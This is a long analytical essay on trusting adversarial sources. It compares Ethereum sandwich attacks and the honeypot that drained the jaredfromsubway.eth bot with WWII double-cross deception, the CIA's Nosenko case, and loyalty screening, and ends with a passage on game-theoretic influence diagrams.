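Recent counts of sandwiches differ by a factor of about two. *The Marginal Effects of Ethereum Network MEV Transaction Reordering* (Mizrach and Yoshida, 2025; revised September 2026) reports more than one for every two blocks. *Sandwiched and Silent* (Mancino and Rezzoli, 2025) reports 120,513 confirmed sandwiches in November and December 2024, or one for every 3.6 blocks.

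Timing probably explains some of the gap. Mancino and Rezzoli's raw data include one opening trade of a sandwich for every 2.4 blocks in November but only one for every four in December. They also counted an attack only if the same address sent both of the attacker's trades, so their count omits attacks that used two addresses. On either count, someone on Ethereum was sandwiched roughly every 25 to 45 seconds.

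Yearly losses are harder to estimate. Victims lost an average of about $140 per attack in the attacks for which Mancino and Rezzoli give dollar figures. If that average held for all attacks, victims would lose about $100 million a year at the late 2024 rate. But the attacks with dollar figures all targeted privately sent orders, and attacks on public orders may differ.

A lower estimate comes from what the attackers pay. Builders pay validators out of "maximal extractable value" (MEV), the money to be made by choosing which transactions go into a block and in what order. From Mizrach and Yoshida's figures, these payments come to about 260 ether on a typical day. They find that fees from sandwiches cover about 9.6 per cent of them. If that share holds across all blocks, sandwich attackers pay validators about 25 ether a day, or $23 million a year at the price of $2,500 that the paper uses.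 They would not go on paying more than they took, so victims probably lose at least that much. Tens of millions of dollars a year is about as precise as the evidence allows. (The paper's headline figure of $7.2 million a month measures something else, namely what all users together would have to pay to guarantee a place in the first quarter of a block.)

The studies also seem to disagree about who keeps the proceeds. In the private attacks that Mancino and Rezzoli studied, the attackers' profits equalled 72 per cent of the victims' losses. But Mizrach and Yoshida cite an estimate that validators received 72 per cent of all MEV in early 2023.

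Both figures could be right. When several bots see the same public order, they bid against one another for the place in front of it. In the example above, each would pay up to $9,500, so most of the money would go to builders and validators. If only one bot can see an order, there is no auction. The profits Mancino and Rezzoli report may also leave out what the attackers paid for their places. Their dollar figures call for some caution, because one attack reportedly earned $37,965 although the largest recorded loss was $2,745.

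### Sending orders privately

The obvious defence is for a trader to keep her order out of the public queue by sending it privately, either straight to a builder or to a service that passes it on. Attackers do this too, and in Mancino and Rezzoli's data, 99 per cent of the trades that opened a sandwich were private.

The same study found that private orders rose from 31.8 per cent of all Ethereum transactions in November 2024 to 50.1 per cent in February 2025. Among exchange trades, the share was already about 70 per cent in the last two months of 2024. Mizrach and Yoshida, by contrast, found just over 98 per cent of transactions in the public queue.

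The disagreement may come from the logs. Mancino and Rezzoli called a transaction public only if a log had recorded it before it entered a block. Mizrach and Yoshida's data also track later stages, including when a transaction becomes final, so private orders may have appeared in their data after entering a block. Mizrach and Yoshida also cite an earlier estimate that put private use at nearly 50 per cent before September 2022. The higher private share is therefore easier to believe, although a log that missed public transactions would exaggerate it.

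Privacy seems to help a great deal. In Mancino and Rezzoli's two months of data, 3.4 per cent of public exchange trades were confirmed sandwich victims, compared with 0.04 per cent of private ones, a ratio of about 95 to 1. The ratio is about 17 to 1 using the raw labels from their data provider, before their own checks. Privacy doesn't account for the whole difference, because people who take the trouble to hide their orders probably set tighter limits too.

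Victims seem to learn this slowly. Within 60 days of a first public sandwich, 37 per cent had sent a private order for the first time, and after a seventh the figure was 54 per cent. But private orders were becoming more common generally, and the study did not compare victims with traders who had not been attacked, so it's unclear how many switched because of the attacks.

The paper drew attention in December 2025 for its finding that private orders had been attacked too. Mancino and Rezzoli confirmed 2,932 sandwich attacks on 3,126 private orders, with losses of $409,000. Outsiders should not have been able to see these orders in time to attack them. An address linked to a bot called jaredfromsubway.eth opened about 65 per cent of the attacks, and Mancino and Rezzoli raise the possibility that someone had compromised the private channels or was colluding with the attacker.

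A more mundane explanation is that many of these orders were public but missing from the log. The log need only have omitted one in forty of the public orders that bots attacked. In that case, each bot's share of the "private" attacks should be similar to its share of all attacks, as it is. *The Predator Becomes the Prey* (2026), an analysis by the blockchain security company Blockaid, attributes about 70 per cent of all Ethereum sandwiches to the same bot.

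Mancino and Rezzoli describe their count of 2,932 as a lower bound, but gaps in the log would make it too high. Their strict checks may have made it too low, because they removed most of the 19,813 private orders that the data provider had labelled as victims. The true number could be well above or well below 2,932. They also checked another innocent explanation, that the orders had become visible in blocks the network later discarded, and found that it could account for only eight.

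Even if nobody has leaked a private order yet, someone has to read each one to put it in a block, so private routing means trusting one of a few intermediaries. Mizrach and Yoshida found that two builders produced nearly 80 per cent of blocks. The larger, Beaverbuild, published little about itself beyond a picture of a beaver and a motto. Builders also sell places in their blocks to sandwich bots, which gives them a reason to let a bot see an order.

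Stock markets have had the same problem. In 2004, the main market-making firms on the New York Stock Exchange paid more than $240 million in fines after trading ahead of their customers' orders. US stock exchanges now generally fill orders by price and then by time of arrival, but Ethereum has no such rule. Mancino and Rezzoli would prefer to change the system itself, for example by letting traders submit sealed orders and open them only once their places in the queue are fixed, so that nobody has to be trusted with the contents.

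### How the bot lost $7.5 million

jaredfromsubway.eth has attacked traders since early 2023. The name refers to a disgraced spokesman for the Subway sandwich chain, and the operator is anonymous. The Block's *Notorious 'jaredfromsubway' MEV bot drained for roughly $7.5 million in counter-MEV honeypot* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the bot committed more than $1.14 million to get ahead of a trade worth a few dollars by Vitalik Buterin, Ethereum's co-founder. It evidently pursued very small profits. *MEV Is a Trap and the Smartest Bots Are the Prey*, a post on a forum run by the research company Flashbots, had already described traps for such bots, which attract attackers because they hold large sums in the programs they trade with.

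On 20 June 2026, somebody used approvals to take about $7.5 million from the bot. An approval lets a particular program move up to a stated amount of one token out of your wallet. It stays valid until the program uses it or you cancel it.

The bot usually sent its tokens directly to an exchange, which required no approval. BlockSec's *~$18M Lost* (2026) describes an exception, when the bot used a wrapper, a program that takes in one token and issues another in return. A wrapper collects the token itself, so the bot had to approve the wrapper first.

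The attacker created fake wrappers and pools for trading the tokens they issued. CertiK's *JaredFromSubway MEV bot Incident Analysis* (2026) reconstructs the first trade. One pool exchanged a fake version of ether for an invented token, fCAP, at about one to one. Another priced each fCAP at about 1.35 real ether. A trader could wrap real ether into the fake version, exchange that for fCAP, and sell the fCAP for more real ether than they started with. The bot put in 0.0074 ether and got back 0.0086, a gain of about $2.

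In the early trades, the wrapper collected the ether as an honest one would, which used up the approval. The attacker then added a switch that made the wrapper issue its fake tokens without collecting any ether whenever he placed an activation order in the same block as the bot's trade. This left the approval open, but the bot's code never checked for that, and the trade looked successful because the bot still received a small profit. To get his activation order ahead of the bot's trade, the attacker paid for a place in the block, as the bot did when it sandwiched people.

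According to Blockaid, the bot granted 423 approvals in 42 transactions, and their size grew from 0.007 ether to about 92. Each approval covered only one trade, but nothing limited the total. The Block cites a report by a developer known as banteg, who found sixteen open approvals of about 92.16 ether each. Together they match the 1,474.58 ether the attacker took. At 18:49 UTC the attacker activated 66 of his fake wrappers at once, and they withdrew that ether along with about $4.9 million in two dollar-linked tokens.

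The attacker's preparations on the blockchain began about 21 hours before the theft, according to the block numbers in the BlockSec and CertiK reconstructions. By CertiK's block numbers, the unused approvals accumulated within the last hour. The Block says the attacker set the trap over several weeks, and he may have prepared for that long without leaving a record on the blockchain.

Reports of a $15 million loss, a figure BlockSec also used, come from an X account that The Block considers a likely impersonator. Protos' *MEV bot JaredFromSubway.eth loses $7.5M to approvals honeypot* reports what appears to be a message from the real operator, written into a transaction. It began "Well played" and gave the attacker 48 hours to return 2,150 ether, about half of what had been taken. Blockaid reports that nobody recovered any of the money.

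### What would have stopped it

The attacker used all three channels. Information leaked through the ledger, where he could study years of the bot's trades and see what it would act on. He influenced the bot by setting up pools whose prices made a worthless token look profitable. He then used the control the bot had delegated through its approvals. The bot was a kind of confused deputy, except that it handed some of its owner's authority to the attacker.

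The bot's trading would have been hard to keep private, since Ethereum publishes every completed trade. The operator could have defeated the bait by restricting the bot to a list of permitted tokens. But BlockSec notes that bots of this kind have to deal with new tokens as they appear, so the operator would have lost part of the business.

Disempowerment had much smaller drawbacks. BlockSec recommends that a bot check after each trade whether the other program has used the approval, and cancel anything left over. This takes a little extra computing, gives up no honest trades, and works even if nobody recognises the fake. With this check, the bot would have kept its small winnings, and the attacker would have lost the money he spent on the bait.

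Blockaid recommends its own product, which refuses approvals to programs the company has flagged as malicious. It says this would have stopped the bot before the first dangerous approval. But Blockaid also says it flagged the attacker's programs while the attack was unfolding, and it doesn't say when it first did so. Less than an hour passed between the first unused approval and the theft, so whether the product would have stopped the bot in time depends on when the first flag came.

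### The Peraire-Bueno brothers

In April 2023, Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, two brothers who studied at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, baited several sandwich bots and made about $25 million in 12 seconds. They ran a validator. Normally, an intermediary called a relay hides the contents of a builder's block until the validator has signed a promise to publish the block unchanged. This prevents the validator from rearranging the bots' trades.

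UA.News' *US court acquits brothers in alleged $25 million Ethereum fraud case* (2026) and BTC-ECHO's *Ethereum* describe how the brothers got around this. Shortly before their validator's turn, they placed eight bait orders, and the bots prepared to sandwich them. The brothers then signed the promise with two of its fields set to zero, which made it invalid. The relay did not check those fields and released the contents. The Ethereum network rejected the invalid block, which left the brothers free to publish their own. They kept the bots' opening purchases but replaced the bait orders with large sales of the same tokens. The bots bought at inflated prices and were left with tokens worth almost nothing. The validator's penalty was about one ether.

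The bait in 2023 worked through influence, as it did in 2026, but the brothers also needed a leak from the relay, and they used the validator's power to choose what went into the block. The operator in 2026 could have closed the dangerous channel with a few lines of code, whereas the bots' owners in 2023 had trusted a relay that somebody else ran, in the same way that ordinary traders now trust private routing.

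Federal prosecutors in Manhattan charged the brothers with wire fraud and related offences in May 2024. Raymond reports in *Mistrial declared for MIT-educated brothers accused of $25 million cryptocurrency heist* that the prosecution called the scheme a "high-speed bait-and-switch" at trial, and the defence called it a legitimate strategy in a very competitive market. The jury could not agree, and Judge Jessica Clarke declared a mistrial in November 2025.

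On 16 November 2026, Clarke acquitted both brothers. According to The Jerusalem Post's *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case*, she ruled that prosecutors had not shown any material misrepresentation, which wire fraud requires. A trader who places an order in the public queue doesn't promise anyone that it will go through. The false fields in the signature were not material either, because the relay never checked them, so they didn't affect what it did. Protos' *Code is Law* quotes her description of Ethereum as a "trustless, highly adversarial environment with no terms of use". She added that she was not deciding whether the brothers had behaved morally or broken some other law.

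The acquittal should end the prosecution, because the US Supreme Court ruled in 1977 that the government can't appeal when a judge acquits after a deadlocked jury. But the acquittal doesn't settle how a court would treat the person who robbed jaredfromsubway.eth, because a trial judge's ruling doesn't bind other courts. That attacker's programs also gave their tokens names such as "Wrapped Ether", which looks more like a false statement than a bait order does. The operator threatened legal action in the message asking for the ether, but somebody would first have to identify the attacker. CertiK traced 3,000 ether of the proceeds to Tornado Cash, a service that hides where money came from.

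## Spy services that trusted too much or too little

Before robbing the trading bot, the attacker let it collect a run of small profits. MI5, the British Security Service, used true reports in much the same way in the Second World War. It controlled Germany's agents in Britain and had them send home a good deal of accurate information, which led the Germans to trust them. Twenty years later, several CIA officers made the opposite mistake from the Germans. They were so sure that Moscow was deceiving them that they imprisoned a defector who was very probably genuine and treated promising leads as bait.

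### German agents under British control

The Germans made their network easy to take over by telling each new agent to contact one already in Britain. One of these contacts, a Welsh-born electrical engineer codenamed Snow by the British, was working for MI5 and handed the newcomers over. Tavares (2001), in *Operation Fortitude*, writes that Germany sent 21 agents ahead of its planned invasion. Twenty surrendered or were captured, and the other killed himself. MI5 turned 120 German agents during the war, according to the historian Christopher Andrew in *MI5 in World War II*.

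From January 1941 the Twenty Committee, named for the Roman numeral XX, or double cross, coordinated what these agents told the Germans. The reports had to include true information the Germans could check, but giving away real secrets could get people killed. Careful timing often solved this problem. Shortly before the Allied landings in North Africa in November 1942, one agent wrote that a convoy had left the Clyde in Mediterranean camouflage. This was true, and the letter was postmarked well before the landings, but MI5 made sure it arrived too late to be of use. The Germans replied that they were sorry about the delay but that the latest reports were "magnificent".

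The man who sent that letter, Juan Pujol, had become a double agent almost by himself. According to MI5's *Agent GARBO*, the British turned him away three times in 1941. He then persuaded German intelligence in Madrid to send him to spy in England, but went to Lisbon instead and made up reports from a guidebook and some reference works. He wrote that men in Glasgow would do anything for a litre of wine. The Germans believed him. Tavares reports that German submarines prepared to intercept a convoy to Malta that existed only in one of his messages. In April 1942, MI6 brought him to London, where MI5 took over his case under the codename Garbo and paired him with a Spanish-speaking officer, Tomás Harris.

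Together they invented 27 sub-agents, among them a Venezuelan in Glasgow and a talkative American sergeant. The sub-agents let Garbo explain away gaps and errors. The US National Counterintelligence Center's *George John Dasch*, part of a history of American counter-intelligence, describes an imaginary businessman near Liverpool who would inevitably have seen some of the ships gathering for North Africa. So Garbo and Harris had him die of cancer that autumn and recruited his widow. The two men sent the Germans so much material that the Madrid station stopped trying to get other agents into Britain. The Germans paid the British network's expenses and had, in effect, delegated its recruitment to MI5.

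### Reading what the Germans believed

Deceivers usually have to guess which of their lies have worked, but the British could often find out because they were reading the radio messages in which Madrid passed Garbo's reports to Berlin. The committee sent a story, saw from the decrypts how the Germans received it, and adjusted the next one, a process Tavares calls a "closed loop". The Germans also gave away what they knew and what worried them in the questionnaires they sent to their agents, and the British used this information to influence them more effectively.

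By the summer of 1943 a British deception staff called the London Controlling Section had set up a routine for deceiving the Germans. The British split each false story into parts and decided when the Germans should have each part and what evidence they would need. They then worked out which imaginary agent could plausibly have seen that evidence. That summer they practised with a sham attack on the French coast near Boulogne. No attack came, but ten days after the operation's climax Garbo's German controller wrote to thank him for "a perfect idea of what is taking place over there".

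The system could still have collapsed at any time. The National WWII Museum's *Secret Agents, Secret Armies* describes a double agent called Treasure, who believed that the British had killed her dog. In May 1944, three weeks before the Normandy landings, she told her MI5 officer that the Germans had given her a control signal, a small change in her messages to show that she was transmitting under duress. MI5 gambled that she would not use it, and she didn't. The signal could protect the Germans only if she was loyal enough to use it.

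### Garbo and the Normandy landings

In 1944 the Allies planned to land in Normandy and wanted the Germans to expect the main attack near Calais, where the Channel is narrowest. So they created the First US Army Group, supposedly waiting in south-east England under General George Patton. It consisted largely of sham radio traffic, dummy landing craft and agents' reports. By May, German intelligence had counted 79 divisions in Britain, but Tavares gives the true number as 52.

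The Allied commander let Garbo warn the Germans of the invasion itself because the landings were too big for a well-placed spy to have missed. On 5 June Garbo told his German controllers to listen at three the next morning, a few hours before the first troops landed. He planned to report then that soldiers near Southampton had received their embarkation kit. According to MI5, the German operator missed the appointment. Garbo complained bitterly, and the Germans thought more of him than before.

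Late on 8 June he sent his most important message. He reported that 75 divisions had been in Britain before the landings. If the Allies used 20 to 25 of them in Normandy, he argued, about 50 were left for a second attack, probably near Calais, so Normandy must be a diversion to draw off German reserves. This reasoning was sound but relied on false figures. He had also included accurate details of the army group that was landing. The National Counterintelligence Center notes that his reports about Patton's army became more believable as German troops in Normandy identified units from the real army group.

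Hitler had a copy of the message by the evening of 9 June. Early the next morning, he cancelled orders sending reinforcements to Normandy, which stopped the 1st SS Panzer Division. Four weeks after the landings, MI5 told Churchill that it knew "for a fact" that the Germans had stopped or recalled divisions because they feared an attack near Calais. MI5 now says two armoured and 19 infantry divisions stayed there through July and August. Tavares counts seven, but includes only divisions suited to offensive operations.

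### Doubts about how much it mattered

*Report No. 50* (1952), a Canadian Army history based on German records, shows that the Germans expected a second landing before they received Garbo's message. On 6 June, their intelligence staff wrote that about 25 large formations of Patton's army group had not yet gone into action, and inferred that another big operation in the Channel was coming. The commander-in-chief in the west agreed. Their expectation therefore owed more to months of reports that had inflated the count of Allied divisions than to Garbo's message.

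On 10 June, Hitler had more than Garbo's reports to go on. Josephine, a German source in Stockholm whom MI5 did not control, had also concluded that there would be another attack. The cancelled order is good evidence that fear of a second landing changed a decision, but we cannot know whether Hitler would have let the division continue if Garbo had kept quiet.

The historian Mary Kathryn Barbier argues in *D-Day Deception* that the Allies could have succeeded without the deception and that writers persistently exaggerate its effect. HistoryNet summarises two of her reasons: Allied bombing had damaged the French railways so badly that the German army near Calais probably could not have reached Normandy in time, and the Germans had expected Calais from the start, so Garbo at most strengthened that belief. The German high command also caused delay on 6 June by refusing until the afternoon to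 release two armoured divisions that the generals in France wanted to send at once.

The bombing is the stronger objection, because it would have limited any reinforcement that Hitler ordered. The point about preconceptions does less to reduce Garbo's importance. Each quiet week at Calais gave the Germans more reason to doubt that a second landing was coming, yet Rommel's army group still feared one on 10 July. The imaginary divisions are the best explanation for why the belief lasted. The deception probably delayed some German troops, but there isn't enough evidence to say that the landings would have failed without it.

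### Real spies whom Moscow took for a trick

While Germany was trusting false spies, the Soviet Union came to distrust its best British agents, the Cambridge Five. One of them, Anthony Blunt, was an art historian who joined MI5 in 1940. Andrew writes that Blunt sent so much material that it began to seem too good to be true. In 1943 Soviet intelligence headquarters concluded that all five were part of a British deception, and it did not accept their information as genuine until a few months before the Normandy landings.

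This suspicion had some basis. MI5 was running a deception on that scale against Germany, and a Soviet officer who had studied it would have learned that even many accurate reports prove little. James Angleton, who headed the CIA's counter-intelligence staff from 1954 to 1974, had learned the same thing first-hand. During the war he served in London in the American branch that worked with the British on double agents, and his friend Kim Philby, a senior British intelligence officer, later turned out to be another of the Cambridge Five.

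### Golitsyn and the "Monster Plot"

In December 1961 Anatoliy Golitsyn, an officer of the Soviet security service, the KGB, defected to the CIA. He told Angleton that Moscow was running a vast deception, that it had a spy inside the CIA, and that it would send false defectors to discredit Golitsyn. Another KGB officer, Yuri Nosenko, approached the Americans in Geneva six months later and defected in early 1964. By then Angleton and two leading officers of the CIA's Soviet division, David Murphy and Tennent Bagley, suspected that Nosenko was one of the false defectors. The CIA imprisoned him without charge for more than three years, mostly in solitary confinement.

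In 1976 the agency asked John Hart, a former senior officer, to review the case. He and a small team spent six months on it, and the CIA (2019) has since released large parts of their study, *The Monster Plot*, named after what people in the agency called the theory. Hart's team accused the officers who handled Nosenko of mistranslating him, leaving out data selectively and deliberately misusing the lie detector. The officers' main method of analysis was "mirror reading", which may at first have meant taking a defector's statements to mean the opposite of what he said. Hart's team could find no definition of it in the thousands of pages that Bagley and his staff left behind.

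The case of two Soviet diplomats shows how the method worked. Nosenko suggested that the CIA try to recruit two old friends, Vladimir Suslov at the United Nations in New York and Vasiliy Vakhrushev in Paris. Both drank heavily, had had marital problems and enjoyed life abroad, and independent sources had told the CIA that they might be open to an approach. Normally, such confirmation would have supported the idea. In July 1964, however, the Soviet division wrote that hearing about Suslov from other sources made it more suspicious that the KGB was offering him. When a Soviet official secretly working for the CIA mentioned Vakhrushev, the division thought the official might be testing its interest.

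Hart's team wrote that the theory had "shattered the whole basis for confirmation". Intelligence officers judge a report partly by whether independent sources support it. If every Soviet source may be taking orders from the same hidden authority, officers can't assume that any of them are independent, and a report that agrees with the others looks as suspicious as one that contradicts them.

Bagley did not always want to turn such people away. In November 1964 he and a colleague told Richard Helms, who then ran the CIA's secret operations, that they could take whatever the KGB was prepared to sacrifice through Vakhrushev and sort the good from the bad. Sorting what a source provides is usually better than ignoring the source. But Helms replied that sorting out Nosenko had already taken months, and he doubted that they wanted another case like it. The CIA later made some attempts to follow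 up both leads.

### What the suspicion did to the CIA

The theory did particular harm because it made volunteers look like probable plants, and volunteers were the CIA's best Soviet sources. According to Hart's team, nearly everyone who gave the agency strategic intelligence from inside the Soviet bloc between 1949 and 1970 had volunteered. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel, had such trouble getting the Americans to take him seriously that he eventually wrote to Queen Elizabeth and President Eisenhower. Angleton later called him a disinformation agent too, but Helms and others resisted, and the CIA kept using his reports.

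In 1968 the CIA's own inspector general criticised the Soviet division for "excessive pessimism" and blamed its preoccupation with Nosenko. Senior officers told Hart's team that the theory had set back American intelligence work by several years. The CIA study says "nobody knows" how many agents and defectors the agency might have gained by treating volunteers better. The team did not have time to search most of the files, so it judged the wider damage largely from a few cases and interviews.

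The search for the spy inside the CIA also ruined the careers of loyal officers. Golitsyn had said that the spy had served in Germany and had a name that began with K and might end in "-sky". Peter Karlow, whose family had once been called Klibanski, fitted this description well enough that he lost his job in 1963. In 1980 Congress passed a law that let the agency compensate officers it had wrongly suspected. In a similar hunt at MI5, the officers Peter Wright and Arthur Martin persuaded themselves that Roger Hollis, a former head of the service, was a Soviet agent. But Andrew writes that Hollis was probably the only person in wartime MI5 who had become suspicious of Blunt.

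Hart's team concluded that Nosenko had been genuine from the beginning. They argued that there was no record of Moscow infiltrating a major Western government with an acknowledged Soviet citizen, and that its successes had come from recruiting people to spy on their own countries. The FBI had also opened espionage cases based on what Nosenko told it, and the KGB would have had little reason to give those agents away. Bagley never accepted this and was still arguing in a 2007 book that Nosenko was a plant. The study acknowledges that no one can be certain about any defector. But the reasons for believing Nosenko are much better than the reasons for treating him as the CIA did.

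The CIA had suffered real betrayals. In the study, Leonard McCoy, a CIA officer who defended Nosenko, attributes Murphy's belief in the plot to a string of failures in Germany, where agents disappeared and the Soviets discovered a secret tunnel. He lists among the causes Heinz Felfe, a Soviet spy in West German intelligence, and George Blake, a Soviet spy in British intelligence. A few such spies could explain many failures. This explanation assumes much less than a plot that directed every Soviet source, and investigators could check it one person at a time.

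### Who supplies the suspicion

An agency that fears deception still needs someone to tell it whom to distrust. Angleton relied on Golitsyn, and trusted him so completely that the CIA never gave Golitsyn the psychological tests it gave others. By calling other defectors plants, Golitsyn could affect which sources the CIA listened to, which officers it investigated and which leads it dropped. A Soviet agent in his position could have done enormous damage without stealing any documents.

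Hart's team did not claim that he was one. Golitsyn seems to have believed what he said, and he gained importance whenever Angleton believed it too. But suspicion spread easily once it no longer depended on ordinary evidence. In the 1970s Edward Petty, a member of Angleton's staff, studied the damage and concluded, again without good evidence, that Angleton himself was probably the Soviet spy.

Blinding was a poor defence for the CIA because the agency gave the most weight to the one man who told it to discount the others.

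### The loyalty programme of 1947

On 21 March 1947 President Truman ordered the screening of all federal civil servants for loyalty. Grounds for dismissal included membership of any organisation the attorney general had listed as totalitarian, communist or subversive, or even "sympathetic association" with one. President Eisenhower introduced stricter rules in 1953. Historians estimate that more than five million people were screened between 1947 and 1956, and that about 2,700 lost their jobs and 12,000 resigned. Nobody knows how many of the 12,000 had anything to hide and how many just didn't want to face an investigation.

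The commenter who counted five strategies under *Diagonalization* read Truman's response to Soviet spying as mainly privacy. Soviet spies in the government were mostly collecting secrets, and dismissing them stopped the leaks. Truman also worried that they would steer the government into bad decisions, and to that extent the purge was disempowerment. But an official who slants his advice is using influence, so dismissing him can also be a form of blinding. The commenter saw executing spies, rather than just dismissing them, as adding vindictiveness.

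*Paranoia* uses the example of Julius and Ethel Rosenberg, whom the US government executed in 1953 after a court convicted them of passing military secrets, including nuclear weapon designs, to the Soviet Union. Many people in America and Europe thought they were innocent, and Albert Einstein was among those who asked for mercy. These supporters did not know that the US Army had been decrypting Soviet intelligence messages in a project called Venona. A 1944 cable described how Ethel and Julius had recruited her brother, and other cables gave Julius the codename "Antenna" and later "Liberal". The decrypts, which the government published in 1995, show Julius at the centre of a productive spy ring. They contain much less about Ethel, who had no codename, but KGB records that became public in 2009 indicate that she also helped to recruit people.

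Prosecutors had left Venona out of the trial and relied on the Rosenbergs' collaborators as witnesses because, as with Ultra, the codebreakers wanted to protect their source. But Moscow had known about the project since the late 1940s through its own spies, so for most of the next half-century the secrecy mainly kept the evidence from Americans. Neither those who doubted that there had been any spies nor those who saw spies everywhere could see the evidence, which proved there had been spies but contained few names.

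Venona identified spies from Soviet intelligence messages about them, while the loyalty boards asked about people's politics. Those questions could identify some spies, since many American spies had been Communists. The army dismissed Julius Rosenberg in 1945 over his party membership, but by then he had been spying for years. Soviet intelligence also told its agents to stay away from the party, so the most careful ones would have passed a test that people failed for having once gone to a suspect meeting. In 1950 the head of the loyalty programme's review board told a Senate subcommittee that the programme's investigations had not found a single case of espionage.

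### Why screening accuses so many innocent people

So few spies would have been hard to find even with a very good test. Suppose an organisation has 100,000 staff, 100 of them spies, and uses a test that catches 90 per cent of spies and wrongly flags only 1 per cent of everyone else.

| | Flagged | Cleared |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 spies | 90 | 10 |
| 99,900 loyal staff | 999 | 98,901 |
| Total | 1,089 | 98,911 |

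Only 90 of the 1,089 people flagged, about 8 per cent, are spies. If the organisation dismisses everyone flagged, it loses 11 loyal people for every spy it removes, and ten spies remain. If it had started with ten spies instead of 100, fewer than one in a hundred of those flagged would be spies.

A second test helps a great deal if it is independent of the first. If it were just as accurate and given only to the 1,089 people who failed the first, it would flag 81 of the 90 spies and about ten of the 999 loyal staff. Nearly nine in ten of those who failed both would then be spies, but 19 spies would escape instead of ten. If the second investigator mostly reads the file that the first one compiled, however, the same innocent people will probably fail again. Karlow's accusers needed evidence that didn't depend on Golitsyn's letter K.

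The harm also depends on what happens to the people flagged. Moving someone to work that doesn't involve secrets during a second inquiry does much less harm than dismissing or imprisoning them, and it ends a real spy's access to secrets just as quickly.

### What could have told the two failures apart

The Germans and the CIA made opposite errors in judging the chance that one enemy controlled all their sources. Suppose a German analyst thinks there is an even chance that a large army is in Kent. An honest agent reports an army nine times in ten if it is there, and one time in ten if it isn't. If two honest agents who work separately both report an army, the analyst should be 99 per cent sure it is there.

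Now suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that the British control all the agents and would have them report an army whether or not one exists. Two matching reports then justify only 93 per cent confidence that the army is real, and ten justify only 88 per cent, because ten honest agents would probably not all agree. The analyst should never be more than 94 per cent sure, however many agents agree.

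The Germans behaved as if the chance of common control were close to zero. Garbo falsely reported that two American divisions had moved to the Dover area, and when a Polish officer known as Brutus said the same a few days later, the Germans took it as confirmation. Both men worked for MI5. The CIA officers who believed in the Monster Plot put the chance so close to 100 per cent that no number of reports could change their minds. They were right that very neat agreement is a warning. In the example, ten matching reports raise the probability of enemy control from 5 to 23 per cent, but the agents are still more likely than not to be honest.

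Better evidence had to come from sources that the suspected enemy could not easily shape, which for the Germans mostly meant aerial photographs. British fighters kept most German aircraft away, and on the evening of 6 June Rommel's headquarters reported that without any air reconnaissance it could not judge the situation firmly, according to *Report No. 50*. Photographs might have misled the Germans too, because the Allies had put out dummy landing craft in case a plane got through. A source could also be independent of the enemy and still be wrong, as Josephine was in agreeing with Garbo.

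A more practical test of a source is how much its reports have harmed the other side. Colonel Fellers's cables led to the deaths and capture of British raiders. Garbo's best reports kept arriving just too late, so an officer who gave credit only for timely warnings would have found little to praise in two years of letters. The Germans came close to applying this test unintentionally in the summer of 1944, when they pressed Garbo to report where their V-weapons were landing in London, which would have helped them to aim. MI5 pretended that the police had arrested him while he was asking about bomb damage, and after his "release" the Germans congratulated him and asked no more about V-weapons. They should have wondered why their best agent could not answer the one question whose answer would have hurt the British most. Nosenko did well by the same test, since the FBI's cases against Soviet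 agents were real losses for the KGB.

The enemy may accept losses on purpose to build trust, so passing this test is evidence that a source is genuine but not proof. The test also requires somebody to write down in advance what would count for and against a source. Hart's team found that the CIA had no written criteria for judging defectors, and that Angleton never set out his evidence for the plot in a single complete document. Analysts could study his files only after he left, and they could not support his main claims.

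Both services had also let too much depend on one person, the Germans on Garbo and the CIA on Golitsyn, with Angleton deciding who saw the files. Limits on access help against an unidentified spy. Blunt, for example, could not have passed on papers he never saw. But they also let Angleton keep his theory from people who could have criticised it. The CIA began to recover when Helms, by then its director, gave the case to his deputy, Admiral Rufus Taylor, who had no stake in the theory. Helms promptly accepted Taylor's recommendations, and Nosenko went free.

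## Whether the three channels cover every case

Admiral Taylor, a reviewer with no stake in the theory, helped the CIA without blocking any channel. He doesn't obviously fit any of the three strategies in *Paranoia*: blinding, purging and unpredictability. The user Unnamed asked habryka why there are exactly three, and Taylor's case raises that question again.

habryka first answered in the comments under *Paranoia* with a toy model. A bigger agent simulates a smaller one and controls some of the inputs through which the smaller one observes the world. It looks for settings of those inputs that produce the behaviour it wants, whatever the other inputs contain. The smaller agent can stop relying on the controlled inputs, hide how it works, or make its choices harder to predict, for example by tying them to inputs the bigger agent can't touch. habryka could think of nothing else to vary, but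 added that "maybe it's just a lack of imagination".

Hiding how you work is a form of privacy, but *Diagonalization* lists purging instead of privacy. It also acknowledges that many of the most effective strategies don't fit its list well, including networks of trust, independent auditors, randomised experiments and getting better at working out the truth for yourself. In a footnote, it acknowledges that it is defending one intuitive list of three with another.

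These concessions are a serious problem for a complete list of defences, but less of a problem for a list of channels. If you hire an auditor to check your partner's invoices, or stand outside the station counting with a clicker, every channel stays open but the adversary gains less through it. People could go on inventing defences without finding a fourth way for an adversary to profit through you. A better test is to draw every path by which one player can profit from his choice, and check whether any path falls outside the three channels.

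### Games drawn as diagrams

Daphne Koller and Brian Milch devised the multi-agent influence diagram, a way to draw games like this. *Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2021) explains the conventions. Circles stand for chance events, rectangles for decisions and diamonds for payoffs. A solid arrow into a circle or diamond shows what its value depends on. A dotted arrow into a decision shows what the player knows when choosing.

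In the diagram for the station site, a circle represents the number of passers-by, and rectangles represent your partner's advice and your bid. A dotted arrow runs from the passers-by to his advice, because he has watched the street, and another runs from his advice to your bid. Your payoff depends on the passers-by and the bid, and his depends on the bid. He can mislead you because no arrow runs from the passers-by to your bid. You could add one by spending an afternoon counting passers-by with the clicker.

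*On the Reasoning Patterns of Agents in Games* (Pfeffer and Gal, 2007) examines what such a diagram must contain for a decision to matter to the player making it. A decision matters if, given something the player might observe, two of his options have different expected payoffs. Its theorem assumes that all players use "well-distinguishing" strategies, which never respond to information irrelevant to the player's own payoff. Under that assumption, every decision that matters fits at least one of four patterns, which *Identifying reasoning patterns in games* (Antos and Pfeffer, 2008) describes informally.

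In a direct effect, a player's choice changes his own payoff without first changing anyone else's decision. For example, your partner uses his signature to overpay a tyre supplier he partly owns.

In manipulation, the adversary changes what another player's options are worth to her so that she does what he wants. For example, your partner offers to refurbish your old shops at his own expense if you put off expanding, so you leave the station site to the rival chain.

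In signalling, one player knows something that matters to another, and his action affects what she believes about it. For example, your partner tells you the street empties after the morning rush, and you decide not to bid.

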